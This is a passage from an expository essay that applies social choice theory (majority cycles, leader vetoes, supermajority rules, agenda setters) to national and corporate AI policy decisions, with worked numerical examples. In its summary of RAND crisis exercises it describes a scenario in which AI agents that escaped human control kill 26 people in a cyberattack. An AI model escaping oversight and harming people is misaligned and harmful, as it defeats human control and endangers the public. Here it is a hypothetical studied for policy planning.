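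Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea with Deliberative Polls, in which randomly chosen citizens answer questions about an issue, discuss it with one another and with experts, and answer the questions again. They measured the largest share of participants whose preferences were single-peaked on one common line. This share tended to rise after discussion, and rose more on issues that had received less public attention.

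The measure needs some care. With three options, at least one of them is the last choice of no more than a third of the people, as long as nobody is indifferent. Putting that option in the middle of the line makes at least two thirds of the group single-peaked. So the three factions, at 67%, have the lowest score that any group can get. A high score is no guarantee against cycles either. Suppose 100 people rank three policies as follows:

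- 49 people rank acceleration first, licensing second and a pause third.
- 49 people rank licensing first, a pause second and acceleration third.
- 2 people rank a pause first, acceleration second and licensing third.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when 98% of voters have single-peaked preferences on a line from acceleration through licensing to a pause. For example, acceleration can beat licensing by 51 to 49, licensing can beat a pause by 98 to 2, and a pause can beat acceleration by 51 to 49. Such a cycle needs two large blocs of almost exactly equal size, so it is unlikely in a big electorate, but a closely divided legislature could come near it.

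Ingham doubts that discussion removes cycles. In another experiment with a Deliberative Poll, Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found that discussion brought preferences closer to single-peakedness. But their participants had a Condorcet winner beforehand, so there was no cycle to remove. Ingham also points out that agreeing on which issues matter is not enough, because people would have to agree that only one does. If everyone agrees that both the pace of AI and export controls matter, the group will almost never have a Condorcet winner. Ingham sees no obvious reason why discussion would lead people to agree that only one issue matters.

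### From voters to people who make AI policy

The evidence from elections is strong, but it comes from voters ranking a few parties, whereas officials or executives designing a policy have endless options. Suppose a legislature divides an AI budget between military systems, safety research and chip factories. Even if every member is moderate, in the sense of always preferring a compromise between two budgets to the worse of the two, Ingham notes that there is almost never a division of the money that beats all the others by majority vote. Barbaro and Kurella's findings do not contradict this, because no survey can ask about every possible budget.

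Whether the three officials on the earlier map have a Condorcet winner depends on which policies they can choose from. If they could choose only among their own favourites, C's favourite, (3, 5), would win. It is 5.8 units from A's favourite and from B's, while those two are 6 units apart, so A and B each prefer it to the other's favourite. But if anybody may propose an amendment, A and B both prefer (3, 1.5), and every policy after that will lose to some other proposal. A researcher who surveyed the officials about only their three favourites would have found a Condorcet winner and no sign that a single amendment could defeat it.

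Small groups are also less protected from cycles than large ones. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which 15 voters had preferences based on positions on a map, a common method in political science. The voters had a Condorcet winner 98% of the time with 3 options but only 59% of the time with 50. A group of 15 is closer in size to a cabinet or company board than to an electorate, and a policy with several adjustable parts can easily have 50 versions.

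On the other hand, many decisions end as a choice between two or three packages prepared in advance. A board may have to approve or delay a model's release, and a legislature may have to choose between two rival bills and no bill. At that stage, the low rate of cycles among voters is a better guide, if the people deciding have a similarly orderly view of the options.

Barbaro and Kurella's explanation depends on voters sharing a picture of where parties stand on the left–right scale, which they have had decades to learn. AI policy has no equally familiar scale, so a shared picture is harder to assume. A security hawk and a chip exporter may both want fast development but disagree about export controls, while a safety advocate may agree with the hawk on controls and with neither of them on speed.

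## The view that one leader makes the actor coherent

Even if the people who make AI policy disagree in ways that produce cycles, one of them may have the final say. A president's own preferences can be complete and transitive whatever her advisers want, so perhaps a modeller can treat them as the country's. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita defended this approach in *The War Trap* (1981), a book on why states go to war.

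### A leader who must approve

Like the sceptics, Bueno de Mesquita began with the problem that the result can depend on the agenda when majorities cycle. He concluded that a state acts with a purpose only if its decision-makers agree or one of them dominates. They seldom agree about going to war, so he modelled each state as a single strong leader who maximises expected utility. He thus accepted Arrow's theorem and gave up its non-dictatorship condition.

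Bueno de Mesquita called leaders dictators only in the sense that a state cannot start a war without its leader's approval. A leader who wants a war may still fail to get one. This is a much weaker kind of dictator than Arrow's, whose every strict preference becomes the country's. Bueno de Mesquita's leader is a veto player, meaning a person or body whose agreement is required for any change of policy.

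A rival can therefore learn more from a leader's veto power about what a country won't do than about what it will do. If a crash programme to build advanced AI needs the president's approval and she opposes it, a rival can rule it out, but if she favours it, Congress may still refuse to fund it.

The argument also fits war better than it fits AI. A leader can keep her country at peace by refusing to approve a war, but she can't end an AI race by withholding approval, because companies keep developing AI unless somebody stops them.

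### What a veto does to a cycle

*Advice and Consent* (Haney, Herzberg and Wilson 1992) examines how well the single-leader assumption holds when the leader has advisers. In its model, advisers choose proposals from a policy space. If enough of them support replacing the current policy with a proposal, the proposal goes to the leader, who accepts or vetoes it. An accepted proposal becomes the current policy, and the process continues until the leader stops it. The leader cannot make proposals herself because she relies on her advisers to find options.

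The three officials from the earlier map have favourite policies of (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 5), where the first number is the pace of AI development and the second is the tightness of export controls. Majority votes took them from (3, 1.5) to (5.9, −6.3), which all three liked less than the policy they started with. Suppose they now need the approval of a president whose favourite is (3, 10). She wants the same pace as the third official but controls twice as tight.

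| Policy | Officials who support the change | Distance from the president's favourite | President's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1.5) | | 8.5 | |
| (0.1, 3.2) | A and C | 7.4 | Accept |
| (5.9, 6.5) | B and C | 4.5 | Accept |
| (5.9, −6.3) | A and B | 16.6 | Veto |

Every change the president accepts brings policy closer to her favourite, so policy can never return to an earlier point. Her veto stops policy from cycling even though the officials' majority preferences are still circular.

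Haney and colleagues prove that a leader's veto guarantees at least one stable policy, meaning one that no proposal can replace. The leader's own favourite is always stable, since she would veto any move away from it. Other policies can be stable too, because the leader can block changes she dislikes but can't make her advisers propose the ones she wants.

In the example, every policy on the line from C's favourite, (3, 5), to the president's, (3, 10), is stable. At (3, 7), no change can please both C and the president, because the policy lies directly between their favourites. A and B could agree on a change without C, but any policy they both prefer has looser controls, and the president would veto it. Someone who knew only the president's preferences would predict controls of 10, when they might stay at 5.

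The veto prevents cycles, but it does not give the country a ranking that payoffs could represent. At a pace of 3, the country would never replace controls of 6 with 9, or 9 with 6, because the officials block one change and the president blocks the other. The same is true of 6 and 12. If this means the country is indifferent, 9 and 12 must both have the same payoff as 6. But everyone would agree to replace 12 with 9, so 9 must have a higher payoff than 12.

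The range of stable policies depends on how far the president's views are from her advisers'. If her favourite policy were inside the triangle formed by the advisers' favourites, it would be the only stable one. Haney and colleagues expect real leaders to choose advisers who share their views, in which case the results would look the same as if the leader had decided alone. The single-leader assumption is therefore riskiest when the president disagrees with all her advisers.

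### Leaders and advisers in the laboratory

Haney and colleagues tested the model on volunteers at Indiana University. Each group had five advisers and a randomly chosen leader, who all communicated only through computers. Any adviser could propose a policy, represented by a point on a map of 300 by 300 units. If another adviser seconded it, the five voted on whether to replace the current policy, and the leader accepted or vetoed any proposal that passed. When the leader ended the process, everyone earned money according to how close the final policy was to their own favourite point. Each group played a practice round and then two rounds for money.

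Across rounds, the experimenters varied whether the advisers had a Condorcet winner among themselves and whether three or four of the five advisers had to agree on a proposal. The leader's favourite was always far from most of the advisers' favourites, which made this a hard test of the single-leader assumption.

| Did the advisers have a Condorcet winner? | Advisers who had to agree | Final policies that the model predicted to be stable | Average distance from the leader's favourite |
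|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3 of 5 | 1 of 8 | 125 |
| No | 4 of 5 | 6 of 8 | 182 |
| Yes | 3 of 5 | 0 of 8 | 113 |
| Yes | 4 of 5 | 5 of 8 | 123 |

The model seems to do badly when three advisers had to agree, mostly because the stable policies then formed a thin line that a group could easily miss. When four had to agree, the stable policies filled a wide area that was much easier to hit. In 27 of the 32 decisions, none of the proposals made could have replaced the final policy. So the groups had usually gone as far as their proposals allowed, even if they had not found the points that the theory predicted.

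The distances are better evidence of the leader's power. When the advisers had no Condorcet winner, the average of their favourites was 178 units from the leader's favourite. Final policies averaged 125 units away when three advisers had to agree, so the veto clearly helped the leader. With four required, the average was 182, so the leader gained almost nothing. When the advisers did have a Condorcet winner, it was 150 units from the leader's favourite, and final policies were closer on average under both rules. The difference between the rules was not statistically significant in that case.

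In the rounds where there was no Condorcet winner and three advisers had to agree, leaders vetoed 60 of the 90 changes that the advisers passed. One leader in these rounds got policy close to his favourite and then vetoed 15 proposals in a row, but eventually accepted one that cost him $11.62. In at least two other rounds, leaders accepted a change that left them worse off. Some may have hoped for a better proposal later, but such choices are hard to reconcile with the theory that the leader makes the group coherent.

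Haney and colleagues thought that models with a single leader were broadly right about large questions, such as when a state goes to war, but that advisers also move policy towards what they want. The experiment was small, with eight decisions in each condition, and the analysis treated two decisions by the same group as independent. The experiment also gave the leaders fixed goals, whereas a president who is unsure what she wants from AI might be more open to persuasion.

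### Requiring more than a majority

A group without a leader can also avoid cycles by requiring more than a simple majority for any change. The strictest such rule is unanimity, which gives every member a veto. Cycles are then impossible, because every member would have to approve each step, and no member's own preferences are circular.

The same reasoning shows how large a majority has to be. Suppose a group would replace A with B, B with C, and C with A. Each change needs a winning coalition, a set of people with enough votes to make it. Anyone who belonged to all three coalitions would have cyclic preferences themselves. So a cycle of three options requires three winning coalitions such that no one belongs to all three.

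The Nakamura number of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that if there are fewer options than this number, there is always at least one option that no other can beat. For five people under simple majority rule, the number is 3. For example, the first three people, the last three, and the first, second and fourth are winning coalitions with no member in common. If four of the five must agree, each winning coalition can leave out only one person, so it takes five coalitions to leave everyone out at least once, and the number is 5. Four options can't form a cycle under that rule, but five can. If one person has a veto, that person belongs to every winning coalition, so the options can't form a cycle however many there are.

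Schofield, Grofman and Feld showed in *The Core and the Stability of Group Choice in Spatial Voting Games* that requiring a large enough supermajority guarantees a stable policy, even when there are infinitely many options. Under standard assumptions about preferences, requiring more than two thirds of the votes is enough when there are two issues. The threshold rises to three quarters with three issues and nine tenths with nine. If AI policy involves many separate issues, only a rule close to unanimity can guarantee stability, although a weaker rule may work for the preferences that people actually have.

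Real supermajority rules can fall below these thresholds. As Demange (2024) explains in *Stable outcomes in simple cooperative games*, most proposals from the European Commission need the votes of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population. If the European Union's 27 members formed three blocs of nine countries, each with a third of the population, any two blocs could pass a law. The blocs could then have the same majority cycle as the hawks, safety advocates and exporters.

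A demanding rule protects the status quo, whether or not it is any good. If all three officials on the map had to agree, every policy inside the triangle of their favourites would be stable, including (3, 1.5). Haney and colleagues' experiment had a similar result. When four advisers had to agree and there was a Condorcet winner, only six of 307 proposals could have won enough votes. When there was no Condorcet winner, five of the eight groups changed policy once and then got stuck.

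A rule that makes AI law hard to change would protect whatever policy a country already had, whether that was a careful licensing system or an unregulated race.

### What leaders do not control

A leader with a veto can choose only among the options that reach her. The advisers in the experiment sometimes sent back a proposal the leader had already rejected, and in one round the leader used seven of eight vetoes on the same proposal. A president could ask for other options, but that takes time, and she may not know what to ask for. She may also be able to choose the order in which her advisers compare options, as Kennedy could in Slantchev's example. But Haney and colleagues point out that a leader who can manipulate an agenda won't necessarily do so.

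A leader may also have trouble getting her decisions carried out. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) argues that the head of a government agency cannot fully control its civil servants, who have their own preferences and whom she can't easily dismiss. In Jo's model, a subordinate sets a policy and the boss can change it, but doing so takes time and effort.

Suppose an agency can set export controls on AI chips at 0, 1 or 2, where higher numbers are stricter. The subordinate wants 0 and the boss wants 2. Each loses one point for every unit between the policy and their favourite, and overruling the subordinate costs the boss 1.5 points. The agency's choice between any two policies is then as follows:

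- Between 0 and 1, the subordinate chooses 0. The boss would gain only 1 point by changing it, so she leaves it alone.
- Between 1 and 2, the subordinate chooses 1, and the boss leaves it alone for the same reason.
- Between 0 and 2, the boss would gain 2 points by imposing 2, so the agency ends up with 2.

The agency chooses 0 over 1, 1 over 2, and 2 over 0. These choices form a cycle even though there are only two people and one issue, and both people have single-peaked preferences. The median voter theorem doesn't apply because the agency does not decide by majority vote.

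Jo's model still predicts what the agency will do. If the agency can choose any level of control, the subordinate will set 0.5, which is just close enough to the boss's favourite that she won't bother to change it. If a new boss wants a level from 0 to 1.5, the subordinate can safely set 0. Replacing a boss who wants 1.5 with one who wants 0.5 would therefore leave the level at 0. Jo suggests that this may keep policy stable for long periods, because civil servants usually stay in their jobs longer than their bosses do.

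The model also implies that a politician may do better with an agency head who disagrees with her. A president who wants controls of 1 would get 0 if she appointed someone who also wanted 1, but she would get 1 if she appointed someone who wanted 2.5. A foreign government that inferred the president's views from that second appointment would think her much more hawkish than she was.

Leaders are also temporary. *Why Leaders Fight*, by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, mainly argues that individual leaders affect decisions to go to war (reviewed in Serwer 2016, *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*). This supports Bueno de Mesquita's focus on leaders, but it also means a country's goals may change with its leader partway through a long race, as they do when Quiggin's rival parties take turns in power. Companies can have the same problem, although a founder who controls the votes is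 harder to replace.

Some decisions have no single dominant leader. *Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How* (1989) distinguishes decisions made by a predominant leader from those made by a single group or by several autonomous actors. Who decides can change with the problem, even within the same government. A president might decide alone how to respond to the theft of a powerful AI model, for example, but need Congress to fund a national research programme. A modeller would therefore have to defend the single-leader assumption separately for each decision.

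### A simulated National Security Council

RAND has run exercises on how a president's advisers might handle a crisis over artificial general intelligence (AGI). By the time it published its first report on them in October 2025, it had run 52 using nine scenarios, according to RAND's Girven. The participants typically play members of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and security policy. They discuss options that their staff have prepared and recommend a response. Unlike in Haney and colleagues' experiment, nobody plays a president who accepts or rejects the recommendation.

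*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. Participants first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants who worried more about falling behind China tended to favour speeding up American development or countering China's. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Recommendations also depended on whether participants thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and on how much time they thought they had.

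Bueno de Mesquita's first route to coherence, agreement among the decision-makers, may therefore not be available in such a crisis.

The second scenario concerned a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with a total of 50 participants, including seven current or former senior government officials. At first, nobody knew who was responsible. Participants said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would require pre-empting Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. They said that an attack by an AI that had escaped human control would instead require rapid cooperation with China to stop the AI from spreading, and they did not think the United States could do both.

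In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack. A president who had begun to confront China would then have good reason to seek its help. Chinese officials could mistake this for incoherence or a change in her goals, when only her information had changed. A modeller who sees a government reverse its policy should therefore check whether it has learned something new before attributing the reversal to cyclic preferences.

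New information would not settle every disagreement. In the two runs that discussed what the public should do, some participants wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that this would wreck systems the country needed, and they reached no consensus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants' recommendations depended on judgments such as whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

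The exercises are evidence of how such a group deliberates, but not of what a real government would choose. The participants played roles for two hours, and many in the cyberattack scenario were policy analysts rather than officials. RAND's notetakers recorded the issues people raised but not how each person ranked the options, so the reports don't show whether majority preferences would have cycled.

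They do suggest that speed could change who has influence over the president. In the scenario about the race, participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. A president who bypassed them would have less time to look for alternatives and would depend more on whoever had prepared the first set of options.

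## The view that rules and agenda control make a group coherent

An agenda setter decides which proposals a group votes on and in what order. Similarly, a president who chooses from a short list of options shares power with whoever wrote the list. Some political scientists think that agenda setters, committees and voting procedures explain why governments can behave consistently even when their majorities cycle. If they are right, a modeller may be able to treat a country as a single player because of its rules, regardless of its people's preferences.

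### Any goal in two votes

In the hypothetical country with three factions, majorities prefer leading alone to a race, a race to mutual restraint, and mutual restraint to leading alone. Suppose a committee chair picks two of these goals for a first vote, and the winner then faces the third goal in a second vote. If everyone votes for the goal they like better each time, the chair can get any result.

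| Goal the chair wants | First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead alone | Both race or both restrain | Both race | Both race or lead alone | Lead alone |
| Both race | Both restrain or lead alone | Both restrain | Both restrain or both race | Both race |
| Both restrain | Lead alone or both race | Lead alone | Lead alone or both restrain | Both restrain |

The chair doesn't need a vote, just as President Kennedy didn't in the missile crisis example, because she can get her favourite option chosen by putting it last on the agenda.

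Groups other than legislatures also decide through a sequence of votes. *No Way Out* (2025) lists boardrooms and international negotiations among its examples.

### How committees keep policy in place

The chaos theorems assume that anybody can propose anything. Real organisations restrict proposals, and Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, showed that such restrictions can stop majorities from endlessly replacing one policy with another. He focused on three kinds of rule: a committee system that divides the work, jurisdictions that limit each committee to certain issues, and limits on how the whole body can amend a committee's proposal. Rules like these can produce a structure-induced equilibrium, a policy that no permitted proposal can beat, even though a forbidden one could.

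The three officials on the earlier map have favourites of (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 5), where the first number is the pace of AI development and the second is the tightness of export controls. When they could vote on any proposal, they ended up at (5.9, −6.3). Now suppose one committee may propose changes only to the pace and another only to export controls:

- On pace, the officials want 0, 6 and 3. The middle value wins, which moves policy to (3, −6.3).
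- On export controls, they want 0, 0 and 5. The middle value wins again, which moves policy to (3, 0).

Policy then stays at (3, 0), and it would have ended up there from any starting point. Officials A and C both prefer (2, 1), but that proposal changes policy on both issues, so neither committee can make it.

The country now behaves like a person whose favourite policy is (3, 0), but this favourite depends partly on how the committees divide the issues. Suppose instead that the first committee could only raise or lower both numbers by the same amount, and the second could only raise one number and lower the other by the same amount. Starting from (3, 0), B and C would support the first committee's proposal to move to (4.5, 1.5). A and C would then support the second committee's proposal to move to (3, 3), and policy would stay there. Export controls would be at 3 instead of 0, although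 no official had changed their mind.

A structure-induced equilibrium can also be worse for everyone than another available outcome. Suppose three legislators each want to spend $1 billion on a different AI programme and nothing on the other two. If they vote on one programme at a time, each programme loses two to one, and they spend nothing. If each legislator prefers budgets closer to their favourite, all three would rather spend a third of a billion on each programme. Allowing them to vote on packages would solve this problem but would also bring back the cycles.

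Shepsle and his colleague Barry Weingast used this idea to answer Tullock's question of why legislatures are so stable. Tullock had credited negotiation, but they argued that bargaining and vote trading can't explain stability on their own, and that policy is stable because the rules restrict which deals legislators can make.

Such restrictions are weaker if members can get around them. Shepsle and Weingast, in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, point out that a committee cannot rely on its power to block and propose bills, because other members can force a blocked bill out of the committee with a discharge petition and amend the bills it proposes. Krehbiel, in *Sophisticated Committees and Structure-Induced Equilibria in Congress*, defends Shepsle's theory as a useful guide to Congress but corrects some of its simplifications.

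### Fighting over the rules instead

William Riker replied in 1980, in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, that the same instability can affect the rules themselves, because people who dislike what a rule produces have a reason to change it. He therefore called institutions "congealed tastes", meaning that they reflect what people wanted when they made them. He thought institutions were stable enough to study but not permanent.

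If the three factions have to elect the chair who will arrange the votes, their cycle over goals can return as a cycle over candidates for chair. Suppose each faction has a candidate who would use the job to get that faction's first choice. Electing the hawk means leading alone, electing the exporter means a race, and electing the safety advocate means mutual restraint. Majorities then prefer the hawk to the exporter, the exporter to the safety advocate, and the safety advocate to the hawk.

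The usual answer to Riker is that rules are harder to change than policies. Changing them takes time and may need more than a simple majority. It is also risky, because a rule that helps a faction on one issue may hurt it on another.

Suppose each faction in the example values its first, second and third choices at 3, 2 and 1 points. Whenever a majority wants to replace the chair, each faction in that majority would gain exactly 1 point from the change. If each would lose more than 1 point in a fight over the chair, the current chair will survive. This is true whichever of the three candidates is chair, so the country's goal depends on who became chair first.

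Shepsle later took up Riker's concern in *The Rules of the Game* (2016), which contrasts two views of institutions. The economist Douglass North regarded institutions as the rules of a game. On the other view, the rules are part of a wider equilibrium, so they last only while people have reason to follow them. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, add that people break, reinterpret and revise rules. AI policy gives them many opportunities to do so, since it involves defence, trade and science, and several committees could plausibly claim the same bill.

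### When voters can see what is coming

The chair in the first example relied on voters who didn't look ahead. Suppose she wants the country to lead alone and announces that the first vote will be between a race and mutual restraint. The exporters like a race best, but they can see that it would lose the second vote to leading alone, their last choice. Mutual restraint would beat leading alone, so the exporters join the safety advocates in voting for restraint, and it wins both votes.

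The chair can get around this by holding the vote on the race last. The first vote is then between leading alone and restraint. The safety advocates prefer restraint, but they know it would lose to the race, which they like least. So they vote with the hawks for leading alone, which then beats the race.

With more options, voters' foresight can limit an agenda setter. In 1984, Shepsle and Weingast studied a setter who must announce her whole list of proposals in advance. They found that she can get only policies that the starting policy does not cover, where "cover" has the same meaning as in the definition of the uncovered set.

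*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four policies, which could be four versions of an AI bill. The agenda setter has no vote.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

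Majorities prefer W to X, X to Y, and Y to Z, but all three voters prefer Z to W. Majorities also prefer Z to X and Y to W.

Suppose the current policy is Z, which the setter likes least. If the voters don't look ahead, she can propose Y, then X, then W, and each proposal will pass. If they do look ahead and she has to announce her list first, she can't get W because Z covers it, meaning that Z beats both W and X, the only policy that W beats.

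She can get X, her best achievable outcome, by announcing that she will propose X and then Y. If the voters reject X, Y will beat Z in the second vote. Voters 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, so they accept X, which then beats Y in the second vote.

This limit applies only to agendas in which each proposal faces the winner of the previous vote. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) argues that Congress and other bodies often use other kinds, and that these give the agenda setter more influence even when voters think strategically.

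### Choosing each proposal after the last vote

In many groups, the setter can wait for the result of each vote before choosing her next proposal, instead of announcing a list in advance. Ali and colleagues call this real-time agenda control. It gives her more flexibility, but she can no longer commit to a proposal that she won't want to make when the time comes, so it isn't obvious whether she gains or loses overall.

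In the example, she gains because three rounds of voting let her get W from any starting policy, even though the voters look ahead. In each round she makes one proposal, and the winner of the vote becomes the current policy. The winner of the last round takes effect.

The way to solve the example is to start from the last round and work backwards:

- With one round left, the setter proposes her favourite among the policies that beat the current one. She can therefore move policy from Z to Y, from Y to X, or from X to W.
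- With two rounds left and Z as the current policy, she proposes Y. If the voters reject it, the final policy will be Y anyway. If they accept it, she will move policy from Y to X in the last round. Voters 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, so Y passes and the final policy is X.
- With three rounds left and Z as the current policy, she again proposes Y. If the voters reject it, Z will be the current policy with two rounds left, which leads to X. If they accept it, Y will be the current policy with two rounds left, which leads to W. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so Y passes and the final policy is W.

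The final policy therefore depends on the current policy and the number of rounds left.

| Current policy | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | X | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |
| W | W | W | W |

All three voters would rather have kept Z. They understand exactly what the setter is doing, but they can't stop her because they can't rely on one another to reject every proposal. If Z survived until the last round, voters 2 and 3 would accept Y. Voter 1 likes Y least, so with two rounds left he would join voter 2 in accepting X instead. Voter 3 likes X least, so with three rounds left she would join voter 1 in accepting W.

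Ali and colleagues call a group's choice manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both she and a majority strictly prefer. Suppose there are finitely many policies, nobody is indifferent between any two, and the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one. Ali and colleagues proved that the setter then gets her favourite from every starting policy if and only if the choice is manipulable.

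The proof generalises the table. Each extra round moves the final policy one step along a chain. Each step is the setter's favourite among the policies that beat the previous one. Every step is better for her, so the chain never returns to an earlier policy. If the choice is manipulable, the chain can't stop before it reaches her favourite policy overall.

A chair who shares any one faction's ranking can manipulate the three factions' choice. A hawkish chair could move the country from mutual restraint to a race and then to leading alone.

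Suppose a different chair ranks leading alone first, mutual restraint second and a race third, and the country currently practises restraint. Only a race can beat restraint, and the chair likes a race least, so she cannot improve on restraint. She could get the country to lead alone if she could commit to proposing a race whenever it refused. The hawks and the safety advocates both prefer leading alone to a race, so they would agree to lead. Without that commitment, they know that she would keep restraint if they refused.

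The setter's power usually depends on the group lacking coherent preferences. If majority preferences are transitive and nobody is indifferent, a Condorcet winner exists, and the choice is manipulable only if that winner is the setter's favourite. A group with a coherent majority ranking can therefore resist a setter who disagrees with it.

### Why more issues and more money help the setter

If policy involves only one issue, the setter's power has a firm limit. Suppose five officials want development speeds of 1, 3, 4, 8 and 10, and a setter who wants 10 controls the proposals they vote on. If the current speed is 4, the Condorcet winner, she can't raise it. If the current speed is 1, the official at 4 would accept any speed between 1 and 7, so the setter can get almost 7. More rounds of voting would not get her a higher speed.

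With two issues, the setter still can't always get the policy she wants if her favourite lies outside the area that the voters' favourites enclose. For example, the president whose favourite was (3, 10) could not move the three officials' policy from (3, 7) when she had only a veto. Controlling the proposals wouldn't help her either, because no policy she prefers to (3, 7) could win two votes.

Adding a third issue usually removes this obstacle. Ali and colleagues proved that if people prefer policies closer to their own favourites, a choice with three or more issues is almost always manipulable. Suppose the third issue is government spending on AI safety research. The president, A and B all want to keep spending at its current level, 0, while C wants 3. The president can now propose a move from (3, 7, 0) to (2, 7.3, 0.6).

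| Person | Distance from favourite before | Distance from favourite after |
|---|---|---|
| President | 3.00 | 2.94 |
| Official A | 7.62 | 7.59 |
| Official B | 7.62 | 8.35 |
| Official C | 3.61 | 3.47 |

A accepts tighter export controls in return for slower development, and C does so in return for some safety research. With enough rounds, the president can get as close as she likes to her favourite policy, which includes no extra safety research. Ali and colleagues conclude that an agenda setter can gain from adding an issue to a bill even if she is already happy with the current policy on that issue.

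Their result holds even if the voters almost agree with one another and the setter wants something very different. This is hard to believe as a description of real politics, because the setter may need a very large number of rounds, and each step may offer voters only a tiny gain. If voters ignore such gains, as they plausibly might on the path to (5.9, −6.3), the setter will get stuck early.

The setter can get what she wants much faster when the group is dividing money. Suppose a chair and three legislators are dividing $100 million of AI research funding. The legislators' districts currently get $40 million, $35 million and $25 million, and the chair's gets nothing. In one round, the chair could propose to take the first legislator's $40 million and give the other two a token increase, and they would accept. In two rounds she could take the $35 million as well, and in three she could take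 everything.

Under any rule that requires no more than two thirds of the votes, the setter can get her favourite division within three rounds. If four of five voters must agree, she needs five rounds, which is the rule's Nakamura number. Only a rule that gives somebody a veto can reliably stop her.

Adding side payments to any other decision has the same effect, because the setter can always take something from one voter and share it with the rest. An AI bill is therefore easier for her to control if it also distributes data centres or research grants. She may not have to pay anyone, because the possibility of paying one group at another's expense is enough to change how people vote.

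### Why deadlines matter

The voters in these examples know which round will be the last. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), an earlier version of the paper by Ali and colleagues, reworks the four-policy example without a deadline. In that version, bargaining ends only when the setter proposes to keep the current policy or the voters reject a proposal.

- If the current policy is W, the setter keeps it.
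- If it is X, she proposes W. The voters know that W will last, and a majority prefers it to X, so it passes.
- If it is Y, the voters reject both X and W. Either would end in W, and voters 2 and 3 prefer Y to W.
- If it is Z, they accept Y because they know that it will last. They would reject X or W, since either would end in W.

Starting from Z, the setter now gets only Y, which she could have got in a single round. Without a deadline, she can't use X as a stepping stone, because the voters know that she will replace it with W. A last round lets her promise that a proposal is final.

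Diermeier and Fong (2011) and Anesi and Seidmann (2014) had already found that unlimited chances to reconsider severely weaken an agenda setter. Ali and colleagues proved that a setter does at least as well with several rounds as with one, and at least as well with one round as with no limit. She may therefore benefit from creating a deadline, for example by declaring a crisis or attaching her proposal to something urgent, such as raising the government debt limit.

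It is debatable which version is more realistic. A legislature has to agree on an AI budget before the financial year starts, but it can reopen a rule on chip exports at any time. Ali and colleagues would reply that any policy for a particular date has a deadline, even if nobody knows at first how many rounds there will be. If money is at stake, learning the deadline three rounds in advance usually restores the setter's power. But voters who don't know which proposal will be the last have more reason to distrust each one, so agenda setters probably have more power over AI budgets than over AI regulation.

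### Whether agendas work on real people

Michael Levine and Charles Plott tested agenda power on a flying club that was choosing a new fleet of aircraft, and published the results in 1977. Levine was a member of the club and helped design the agenda for its meeting. The club chose the kind of fleet he wanted. Levine and Plott then ran laboratory experiments in which the agendas they designed often, but not always, led groups to the intended choices.

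The flying club is a single case, and its members did not know that the agenda's designers were trying to steer them. Experienced legislators may spot such a plan and object to the order of votes. The case shows that an agenda can influence an unsuspecting group, but it doesn't test whether an agenda setter can defeat voters who look ahead.

Ali and colleagues also cite research by Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler, who found that committee chairs in Congress have disproportionate influence on policy, and by Alexander Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with authority over procedure. Donors seem to think this authority is worth paying for. But disproportionate influence is much less than the near-total control that Ali and colleagues' theorem predicts, and a chair may also owe some of it to experience or expertise.

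### Whose preferences the behaviour reveals

Agenda control can make a group's behaviour consistent. If a hawkish chair held two rounds of voting each year, the three-faction country would try to lead alone every year, whatever policy it started with. A rival could predict this without knowing anything about the other factions.

But the country would be pursuing the chair's preferences. If an exporter replaced her, the same factions with the same views would choose a race under the same rules. Ali and colleagues call the setter "effectively a dictator", so this view gives up Arrow's non-dictatorship condition, as Bueno de Mesquita's assumption of a single leader did. The view may help a modeller forecast what a country will do while its agenda setter stays in place, but it gives no reason to think the result is in the national interest. In the four-policy example, all three voters would rather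 have kept the original policy.

When the setter has less power, the group's behaviour may not match anybody's preferences. In the example without a deadline, the group ends with Y if it starts from Y or Z, and with W if it starts from W or X. The people and available policies are the same in both cases, so an observer trying to infer what the group wanted would get two different answers. Committees with separate jurisdictions can also produce a policy that is nobody's favourite, such as (3, 0).

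Even a powerful agenda setter does not make the group behave exactly like a person with her preferences. The hawkish chair can move the group from mutual restraint to leading alone only by first getting it to choose a race. Suppose the rival lost its supply of advanced chips and could no longer race.

The country would then choose between leading alone and mutual restraint, and restraint would win because the safety advocates and exporters would outvote the hawks.

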